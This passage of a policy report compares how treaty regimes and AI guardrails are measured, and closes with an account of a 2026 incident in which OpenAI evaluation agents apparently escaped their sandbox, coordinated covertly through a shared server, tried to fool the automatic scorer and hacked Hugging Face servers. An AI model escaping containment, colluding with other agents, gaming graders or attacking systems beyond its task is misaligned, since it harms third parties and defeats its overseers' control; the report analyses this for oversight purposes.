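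Many of the 157 concepts, such as testing, certification and incident reporting, are ways to make AI safer, but a government could have all of them in place without knowing whether anyone was safer. Golpayegani and colleagues recommend turning the principles into technical standards, benchmarks and methods of measurement. They also warn that bodies use the same words for different values, so two governments that both promise "human-centric" AI may disagree about whether either has achieved it.

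The method shows what the documents talk about, but it can't show whether any of it happened. It has other limits:

- EU bodies issued eight of the 13 documents.
- The G20 based its text on the OECD's, so their agreement is not independent evidence.
- One person did the hand coding, and another might have drawn the categories differently.
- The paper's description of its method includes a UN report among the six hand-coded documents, but its table of results has the Council of Europe's convention instead.
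- The collection ends in August 2025, before the agent attacks of 2026.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a scorecard, with 25 criteria applied to seven countries and the EU as their policies stood on 15 August 2026. Scorers look at all of a government's official AI policies together, because a detailed voluntary guide and a short binding law may deal with the same problem. They tie every score to a particular provision and record what evidence is missing, so that others can check their work. A country gets no extra points for having more computing power or a larger economy.

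The framework gives 20 percent of its weight to effectiveness and feasibility, but this part of the score measures readiness, meaning whether the responsible institutions could carry out the policies. Prabhakar and colleagues say they don't estimate how well enforcement works or what the policies achieve. A country could therefore get a high score on the day its law took effect, before any company had obeyed it. A low score is more informative, since a law that no institution is equipped to enforce will probably fail.

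### Grading laws and results separately

The FATF gives each country two sets of grades. For technical compliance, assessors compare the country's laws and institutions with 40 recommendations and rate each as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they judge how far the country achieves 11 outcomes, such as investigating and punishing money laundering, and rate each as high, substantial, moderate or low.

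An AI body could copy several rules from the methodology that the FATF (2022) adopted for its current round of reviews. Only laws in force by the end of the assessors' visit count. A country can get the lowest compliance grade for one serious gap even if it meets the other criteria. The country has to prove that its system works, and if it supplies no evidence, the assessors must conclude that the system doesn't work. They also have to remember that a lot of activity, such as many investigations, doesn't always produce the intended result.

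The two sets of grades differ widely. In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, the FATF (2022) found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. But of the 120 countries it had assessed, 97 percent had low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering. On rules that reveal who really owns a company, 52 percent of countries had adequate laws but only 9 percent were substantially effective, so at most about one in six countries with adequate laws was getting the intended result. The FATF says many countries take a "tick box" approach.

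The FATF credits its own reviews for the improvement in laws. That is plausible, because countries face listing if they do badly, but a comparison between two dates can't rule out other causes. The FATF's grades also don't measure harm. Its highest objective is to protect the financial system from criminal money, and the assessors don't rate that directly.

An AI body could grade countries in the same way. The outcomes below are a sketch of what it might use.

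| Outcome | What the law would need | What the country would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| The government knows which frontier models exist | Companies must report training runs and internal use | Unannounced visits find no unreported models |
| Testers detect dangerous behaviour | Outsiders must test models before release | Testers find faults that assessors have hidden in trial models |
| Companies fix what testers find | The regulator can delay a release | Repeat tests confirm the fixes |
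| Other governments get warnings in time | Companies have a deadline for reporting incidents | In drills, a warning reaches the other country within an hour |
| Breaking the rules is costly | The regulator can impose fines | The regulator penalises the breaches it finds, and companies don't repeat them |

The FATF's timetable would be too slow for AI. Its earlier rounds of reviews took ten years on average, and the current one, which began in 2024, should take six, according to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in about seven months. An AI body could review the few countries that host frontier developers every year and the others less often. Its assessors would also need to see company records that those countries might not want foreign officials to read.

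### A quantity and a deadline

The IAEA sets more precise targets for how much missing nuclear material its inspectors must be able to detect and how quickly they must detect it.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing before it can be used in an explosive.

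The deadline depends on the conversion time, which is the time needed to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The estimate assumes that the cheat has already built the necessary factories and tested the process, and it excludes the time needed to move the material and assemble the bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that inspectors may take longer in a country where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

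For AI, a significant quantity could be the amount of computing with which somebody might be able to train a dangerous model. The table is based on the assumptions that this amount is 10²⁵ operations, that the cheat has the code and data ready, and that the chips run at 35 percent of peak speed.

| What escapes monitoring | Time until a dangerous model could exist | Nuclear material with a comparable role | Its conversion time |
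|---|---|---|---|
| A finished dangerous model | None | Plutonium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 3 days | Pure plutonium compounds | 1 to 3 weeks |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 33 days | Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 11 months | Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

Inspections every six months would probably catch a hidden site of 1,000 chips in time, if inspectors could find it at all, but would be far too late for one of 10,000. Theft of a model would leave no time to respond, so the goal there has to be prevention. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, but the equivalent quantity for AI would have to be lowered as algorithms improved.

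Setting a target doesn't mean that inspectors can meet it. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes a calculation by the physicist Marvin Miller for a large Japanese plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect by measuring the plant's material was

E = 3.29 × σ × A

Here A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between stocktakes, and σ is the relative error in measuring it. The 3.29 comes from requiring inspectors to catch 95 percent of real losses of size E while raising a false alarm only 5 percent of the time. With about 7,500 kilograms a year and an error of 1 percent, E was 246 kilograms, more than 30 times the significant quantity. For a time the IAEA used a looser standard based on what its measurements could achieve. It later dropped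 that standard, and Lyman says it might have done so either to be stricter or to hide how poor the measurements were.

Lyman is a critic of the nuclear industry, his figures date from 2005, and inspectors use seals and cameras as well as measurements. But the same formula gives a discouraging answer for power meters at data centres. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 35 percent of peak speed performs about 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations a year. If the error is 5 percent, the smallest diversion that inspectors could reliably detect is about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, 18 times the assumed significant quantity. Monthly checks would reduce that to about 1.5 × 10²⁵. A cheat could still spread a run over the year, so inspectors would need other methods, such as rerunning samples of the declared work.

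An AI body should therefore publish both the amount it wants to detect and the amount it can detect now. The target alone would lead governments to rely on protection they didn't have, and the current figure alone wouldn't show how much was missing.

### Why a quiet year proves little

Governments will be tempted to treat a year without a disaster as proof that a guardrail works. Suppose serious incidents happen at random and average λ a year. The probability of a year with none is

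e^(−λ)

If events average 0.5 a year without the guardrail and 0.25 with it, the probability of a year with no events is 0.61 without it and 0.78 with it. Such a year is therefore only 1.28 times as likely if the guardrail works. Someone who initially put the chance that it works at 50 percent should raise it to about 56 percent after one such year.

After n quiet years the ratio is e^(0.25n), so it takes about nine years to reach ten, which would raise the same person's estimate from 50 to about 90 percent. Even if the guardrail halved the risk, the probability of nine quiet years in a row would be only about 11 percent. AI will also change so much in nine years that the starting averages will no longer apply.

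One serious incident is also weak evidence that the guardrail has failed. A year with exactly one has a probability of 0.30 without the guardrail and 0.19 with it, so it should lower the estimated probability that the guardrail works from 50 to 39 percent. Calling the guardrail a failure after one bad year would be almost as hasty as calling it a success after one good year.

Officials can learn sooner whether a guardrail works by counting near misses, such as an agent trying to enter a forbidden system and getting blocked, because these happen more often than disasters. Suppose near misses average 20 a year without the guardrail and 10 with it. A count of exactly 10 in one year is then about 21 times as likely if the guardrail works. One year of near misses can therefore be stronger evidence than nine years without a disaster, provided that near misses and disasters have the same causes.

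A good guardrail also makes companies report a larger share of their near misses, which makes the official count hard to interpret. If companies reported 30 percent of 20 near misses before the rule and 90 percent of 10 afterwards, the official count would rise from 6 to 9 although the real number had halved. A regulator could avoid this problem by placing the same number of honeypots in company systems every month and counting how often agents touch them. That count wouldn't depend on company reporting, but it would be too low if models recognised the honeypots.

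### Indicators for one rule

The table applies the four levels to the rule that outsiders must test frontier models before release. The numbers are examples, and governments would have to negotiate the actual ones.

| Level | Baseline | Early sign of success | The rule has failed if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule adopted | Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped had such a duty in July 2026 | Within a year, half the members have a law in force that specifies who tests and what they test | After two years, a member that hosts a frontier developer has no such law |
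| Rule obeyed | Share of frontier models that outsiders tested in the two years before the rule | In the first year, testers finish their report before every release | A developer releases an untested model and the regulator does nothing for 90 days |
| Behaviour changed | How often developers changed or delayed a model because of outside tests in the same two years | Developers fix serious faults, and testers confirm the fixes | In any year, developers release more than one in ten models with a serious fault unfixed |
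| Harm reduced | Near misses per million agent tasks, counted separately for released models and those in internal use | The rate falls faster for released models | After three years, it has not fallen faster for released models |

Governments need to record the baselines before the rule starts, because companies have little reason to reconstruct them afterwards. They should also agree on the failure criteria in advance. Otherwise each government can interpret any result to fit its existing opinion of the rule.

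The third row needs a safeguard, because testers who never report a serious fault may be testing safe models or may be bad at their job. Assessors could tell the difference by giving the testers a few trial models with hidden faults. A tester who missed more than one in five of these faults would fail, and the regulator would stop counting that tester's clean reports as evidence of safety.

The last row compares released models with models that companies use only internally, which the rule doesn't cover. The comparison is imperfect because a company that fixes a fault before release may fix its internal models too. The two groups would then improve together, and the rule would look less effective than it was. In that case, the failure criterion should trigger an investigation rather than an automatic repeal.

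How the rule fails suggests what to change. If companies ignore it, the regulator may need larger fines. If they obey it but still release faulty models, the regulator may need the power to block releases. If they fix all the faults but the harm continues, governments have probably regulated the wrong stage and should extend testing to internal use.

### Costs and false alarms

A testing rule that prevented every release would do well on all four rows of that table, so a fair assessment has to include the rule's drawbacks. Officials could record how long testing delays each model, how much the testing costs, and how many small developers abandon a model because of it. They could also retest each blocked model after six months to see whether the original concern was justified. Governments might decide in advance to consider the rule a failure if the typical delay exceeds 30 days, or if more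 than half of the blocked models turn out to be safe.

When violations are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose inspectors check 500 data centres a month, one of which is breaking the rules. They flag a violator 95 percent of the time and a compliant site 5 percent of the time. Each month they would raise about 25 false alarms and one real one, so only about 4 percent of alarms would be real. Inspectors would need a second check that is easy to carry out before accusing anyone.

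Lyman thinks the IAEA should accept more false alarms to catch more diversions, as airports did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. With the same measuring equipment, raising the chance of detecting a given loss from 95 to 99 percent would raise the rate of false alarms from 5 to about 17 percent. In the example above, that would mean about 84 false alarms a month. That might be acceptable if each alarm led to a short visit, but not if each one meant shutting down the site.

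Investigations can be slow and expensive. At a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel, the amount that inspectors couldn't account for had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994. Much of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment. The operator refused to cut the equipment open until a campaign group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing it. In November 1996 it announced that the unexplained amount was below 10 kilograms. For more than two years, inspectors could not exclude the possibility that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing. An AI agreement should set a deadline for settling each alarm and count a missed deadline as a failure.

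### Aiming at the indicator

Once an indicator affects a company's profits or a country's reputation, people will try to raise their score without improving what it measures. A developer can train a model on questions that resemble the official test. It can call a major new model an update if updates don't need testing, or describe a serious incident as a minor one. A government that wants a good grade can prosecute many small offenders and leave the large ones alone. The FATF's current methodology tells assessors to concentrate on a country's main risks, partly because investigations and convictions are easier to obtain in low-risk areas.

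Monitoring models during use would make some of these tricks harder. *Who judges the judges?* proposes having several automated judges score a model's outputs on criteria such as transparency, each with a weight and a minimum score. The minimum matters because an average can hide a serious failure. If five criteria have equal weight and a model scores 1.0 on four and 0.2 on human oversight, its overall score is still 0.84.

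The scheme skips human review when the judges closely agree. That saves money, but judges built on similar models may make the same mistake, so people should check a random sample of these cases. Developers could also train their models to score well with the judges, so the regulator would need to change the judges from time to time and keep some of them secret.

Officials also have a reason to make the numbers look better than they are, because a regulator that admits its own rule failed may lose its budget. At the British nuclear plant Thorp, the operator and European inspectors wrote in 2001 that a system for tracking material in nearly real time was fully operational. In 2004 a pipe there began to leak, and nobody noticed for eight months. The leak released about 190 kilograms of dissolved plutonium. Assessors from other countries would be less likely to accept a claim like the one made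 in 2001 without testing it. They could start by removing something from the records and timing how long the inspectors took to notice.

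## What earlier treaties achieved

Governments have signed more than 250,000 treaties, but researchers have measured the effects of only a few dozen. Most of the treaties they studied, apart from those on trade and finance, had no detectable effect. Some of the treaties that most resemble a limit on AI did better, but another failed badly.

### What studies of many treaties found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only 82 were good enough to combine, and these provided 199 estimates covering 53 treaties. The review included only treaties among three or more countries, so it leaves out the arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow, the closest precedent for a deal between Washington and Beijing.

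The studies measured outcomes as different as tariffs and child labour. To compare them, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which in its usual form is

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is and shrinks as a study covers more cases, so a large study gets a higher Z than a small one that finds the same effect. The combined results are better evidence of whether treaties have any effect than of how big it is.

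*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. It reports no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security, but acknowledges that some of these may appear ineffective only because they lack rigorous studies. Security treaties are especially hard to assess because success can mean preventing a war.

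The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies linked to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments signed it for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it. These results deserve less weight than the others because nearly every country ratified the convention within a few years, which left researchers almost no non-members for comparison.

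The researchers also compared four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was associated with better results. This is awkward for most AI proposals, which describe inspections in much more detail than penalties. However, oversight of a human rights treaty usually means a committee reads reports written by governments, so the finding is weak evidence about inspectors who can enter a data centre and rerun a company's work.

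According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Poirier, trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism, probably because countries can punish each other without one by raising their own tariffs. Members of an AI agreement could similarly withhold chips or market access, as Trager proposes. But a trade treaty also benefits members that comply, since each gains customers, while a limit on training would mostly require companies to give something up.

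Poirier says treaties among fewer than about five countries seemed to have more effect than those with hundreds of signatories, perhaps because large negotiations weaken the text until everyone can accept it. This favours starting an AI agreement with a few countries, although a small group of like-minded governments may also choose easier problems. Treaties from economic bodies such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not.

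*Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman's own summary, published by Democracy Without Borders, reports that treaties had much smaller effects when researchers measured from ratification than from signing, and none when they measured from entry into force. Hoffman thinks that negotiating a treaty changes what governments consider normal, which may matter more than the legal obligation. But governments may also sign treaties when they are already about to change their behaviour.

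### What high compliance shows

In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that governments generally intend to keep their promises. They concede that this can't be proved statistically, but argue that it is a more useful starting point than assuming states cheat whenever it benefits them. In their view, countries often break treaties because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the staff or money to carry it out, or because circumstances have changed. In such cases, clearer rules and technical help are better remedies than sanctions. For example, fining a government that forwards AI incident reports late because it has no staff to read them would do little to speed up its reporting.

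Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that good compliance may mean only that treaties ask for little. They imagine a school board member who finds that an orchestra makes no more mistakes after losing most of its rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestra has switched to easier music. Governments likewise avoid signing treaties they expect to break. Compliance is informative only if we also know the treaty's depth, which is how much it changes what states would otherwise have done.

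Deeper treaties need stronger punishment. Suppose a cheat gains T once, and the other members respond by abandoning cooperation, which costs the cheat c a year. If each future year counts for 95 percent of the one before, even a permanent breakdown deters cheating only when

T < c × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 19c

The threat of a two-year breakdown in cooperation deters cheating only when the gain from cheating is less than about 1.85 times the yearly benefit of cooperating. In the tariff model that Downs and colleagues use, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of cooperating as the treaty becomes more ambitious. Two periods of punishment can support a 5 percent cut in tariffs, but even permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

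The examples used by Downs and colleagues give uneven support to their theory that ambitious treaties need enforcement. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic weapons froze land-based missile launchers at the existing level, and the second would have allowed the number of warheads to grow by 50 to 70 percent, so both required little of either side. But the treaties at the end of the Cold War abolished a whole class of missiles and cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues discount these treaties because the Soviet system was collapsing, which is reasonable but makes their theory harder to refute.

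The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by size, much as a cap on compute would limit AI. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came out at about 36,000 tons, 3,000 over their limit, and the United States claimed that another clause allowed the extra weight, which looks like ambiguity in the treaty. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent heavier than Japan had announced, which looks like cheating, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

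*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract governments that already meant to comply and also hold them to it later, when they might prefer to back out. That seems right for AI. A government willing to restrain its companies this year might change its mind after an election, and an agreement could make it harder to back out, even if it changed nothing at first.

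The dispute also suggests how to write rules that depend less on trust. From 1954 to 1978, countries tried to reduce oil pollution by limiting how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. Countries then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could see whether a ship had the tanks and could detain it if it didn't, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Almost all tankers complied.

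An AI agreement could similarly require every large data centre to install recording equipment, and chipmakers could refuse to supply sites without it. The comparison isn't exact, because a separate tank prevents pollution by itself, while a recorder only helps inspectors notice a forbidden training run.

### Four treaties beside frontier AI

No earlier treaty dealt with private developers, very fast change, a few essential suppliers, huge expected gains and an unmeasurable harm all at once, so the table is a rough comparison.

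| Condition | Montreal Protocol | Nuclear safeguards | Biological Weapons Convention | Paris Agreement | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the restricted work | Chemical companies | Mostly governments | Governments, using methods that private laboratories also use | Almost everyone | Mostly private companies |
| Technical change | Slow | Slow | Moderate | Moderate | Very fast |
| Essential suppliers | Few | Few | Many | Many | Few |
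| Gain from breaking the rule | Small once substitutes existed | Large for a few countries | Small for countries with nuclear weapons | Moderate | Possibly enormous |
| Agreed measure | Gases in the air | Kilograms of nuclear material | None | Tonnes of emissions | None |

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed to reduce their production and use of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had to halve both by 1999. Later changes banned CFCs from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 in poorer ones, which received money to help them switch. Each country reports every year how much it makes, imports and exports. Members may not buy CFCs from countries outside the agreement.

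The parties have since eliminated about 99 percent of the chemicals that the protocol originally targeted. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Downs and colleagues considered the Montreal Protocol shallow in 1996. They cited economists who thought it recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and noted that most of the early reductions came before ratification. They may be right about the original text, but their view is less convincing for the later bans, which applied to countries such as China and India where CFC use was still growing. The protocol may have begun with easy commitments and added harder ones once all its members could meet them.

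People know the Montreal Protocol works mainly because anyone with the right instruments can measure the banned gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Governments' own reports would not have revealed this, because they showed almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell again.

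Three features of the Montreal Protocol would transfer well to AI. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, as a few companies make its advanced chips. The import ban gave countries outside the treaty a reason to join. Members can also tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, and the new limits bind every member without a new ratification. A compute threshold that has to fall every year needs a similar procedure.

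The atmospheric monitoring used for the Montreal Protocol would not work for AI, because a secret training run releases nothing that a foreign station could detect. Even with CFC-11, it took about six years to notice the cheating. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it could sell the replacements. An AI company that had to stop at a certain size of model would have no substitute product that earned as much.

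### Nuclear safeguards

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors mostly checked that the nuclear material these countries had declared was still there.

Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. Inspectors visited its nuclear complex at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and reported nothing missing. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, with help from intelligence and a defector. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries removing enrichment equipment. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not routinely visit. Iraq had also used an electromagnetic enrichment method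 that the United States had abandoned after the 1940s and few analysts expected anyone to revive.

The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. Countries that accept it must also declare related work that involves no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit other places at 24 hours' notice and take swabs, which can reveal microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. About 140 countries have a protocol in force, but joining is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

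Better inspections helped only as far as governments acted on the findings. In 1992, IAEA samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused inspectors access to two suspicious sites, and the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

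Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. The treaty probably deserves part of the credit, though nobody can say exactly how much, because American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany also helped, and most governments never wanted a bomb.

Iraq is the best historical evidence that inspectors can check declared sites accurately while missing a large undeclared programme. That programme was exposed only because Iraq lost a war. Governments can't count on that happening again, so an AI agreement would need to give inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites from the start.

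Three differences make the AI problem harder:

- Enriching uranium leaves particles that swabs can detect years later, while a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other chip.
- The treaty offered its members help with civilian nuclear power, which they could use without building a bomb. With AI, the commercial gain and the danger can come from the same model.
- Six years passed between the discovery in Iraq and the new protocol. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed to train a given model would fall by a factor of about 730 in that time.

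### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same fermenters can make a vaccine or a weapon, so whether a country is in breach often depends on what it intends. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

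The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the convention required little change from it. The Soviet Union, which would have had to change much more, signed and then expanded its weapons programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, and some of its scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The convention had no inspectors, so neither government had a good way to reassure the other.

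In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists accepted this explanation. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992. Finke notes that this was a rare case of a government confessing to a breach. American and Russian researchers then mapped where the victims had been on one day in April and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

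Governments spent six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories at risk. Members have been asked to exchange voluntary annual reports since 1987, but for decades most did not submit them.

One achievement of the Biological Weapons Convention is that no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that lawyers generally read such treaties as technology-neutral, so the convention still applies to synthetic biology without mentioning it. A compute threshold is easier to measure but quickly goes out of date. An AI agreement probably needs both a broad ban on dangerous purposes and a numerical limit that inspectors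 can check.

The Soviet case also weakens the argument that insiders will expose a secret project. No scientist as senior as Pasechnik defected until 14 years after the convention entered into force, although a very large number of people knew something about the program. An AI project could involve far fewer people. Companies' desire to protect their secrets helped defeat the inspection system in 2001, and secrecy is at least as valuable to AI developers as it was to drug companies.

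The unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions is the existing AI arrangement most like the convention, since neither has inspectors.

### The Paris Agreement

Countries that join the Paris Agreement of 2015 set their own targets for greenhouse gas emissions and must submit new ones every five years. They have to report on their progress, and experts review the reports. Every five years the members also assess their combined efforts. A country that misses its target faces no penalty, and the committee that looks into lapses may only help and advise.

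Many countries don't meet even the procedural requirements on time. New targets were due in February 2025, and Finke notes that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September. More than 100 had done so by the climate conference that November, so the public deadline and the meeting may have had some effect.

When countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, warming under existing policies was projected to reach between 3 and 4 degrees by 2100. By 2025 that projection had fallen to about 2.8 degrees, still far from the agreement's goal of staying well below 2 degrees. Not all of this improvement is due to the agreement. Solar power and batteries also became much cheaper over the same years, partly because of policies that began before 2015.

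Binding targets had already run into trouble under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set them for rich countries, with a penalty for missing them. The United States never ratified the protocol. Canada, which was going to miss its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave. All 36 countries that took part fully in the first period met their targets, but much of the total reduction came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry, most of it before the protocol existed. Kyoto is a strong example of the high compliance that Downs and colleagues distrust.

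AI governance already resembles the Paris Agreement in that developers write their own safety frameworks and decide how demanding to make them. National climate pledges, however, share a unit, tonnes of emissions, so anyone can add them up and calculate how far the total falls short of the goal. That isn't possible with safety thresholds such as OpenAI's "High" and Google DeepMind's "critical capability level", which have no common unit.

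The timetable would also have to change, because a company that revised its pledges every five years could pass several capability thresholds between reviews.

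## How the guardrails now in force have performed

AI guardrails have a much shorter record than these treaties. Most are promises companies have made since 2023, or laws that took effect in 2025 and 2026. Researchers have mainly scored what companies publish about themselves. The evidence on whether companies behaved differently, or whether AI did less harm, comes mostly from the accidents of 2026 and how companies and governments responded.

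### Scores based on what companies publish

In July 2023 the Biden White House persuaded seven AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as letting outsiders test their models and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores all 16 on 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent. The average for model weight security was 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

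The researchers used only what the companies had published, so a zero means that a company published no evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public. Still, the low security scores may reflect real weaknesses. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Dario Amodei thought this was typical of the industry.

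*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored 52 percent, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their rivals. The criteria may be too strict for AI, since nuclear engineers have had decades to learn how reactors fail. The grades also don't measure whether companies follow their frameworks.

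The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. For its summer edition, experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using the US scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
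| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F |

Four companies got a lower grade than in the winter, and only Meta got a higher one. But small changes in a letter grade mean little. OpenAI, for example, missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by only 0.02. The scores for existential safety are more informative because they are low for every company, including the three that do best in other areas.

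Publishing more documents can also raise a grade. If the six areas count equally, xAI could lift its score from 0.65 to about 1.0, roughly a D, by matching Anthropic on information sharing alone. That would help outsiders but would not make its models safer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so its choice of what to grade is not neutral.

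It soon became clear that outsiders could see little of what the companies' AI systems were doing. When the Index came out at the start of July 2026, its reviewers gave OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By then, some of OpenAI's agents had been getting around their internet restrictions for about six weeks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden the models' full ability. Instead, it relied on containing each agent in a sandbox with no direct access to the internet. An internal server supplied any software the agents needed, and a security tool monitored the network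 for suspicious activity.

The agents shared that server, which could reach the outside world, and some found ways to use it to leave messages for each other and get onto the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, took passwords and copied four private collections of code.

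Faulty tests contributed to this. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in unintended ways.

OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for the answers, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack. METR also found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task, so instructions alone would have been a weak safeguard.

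OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Nothing that ended either |
| 27 June | The security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and staff traced it to the hacking tests | On-call staff advised that the tests could continue |
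| 5 July | The shared server had crashed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Rebuilt the server, blocked the routes that agents had used, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced that somebody had hacked it | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
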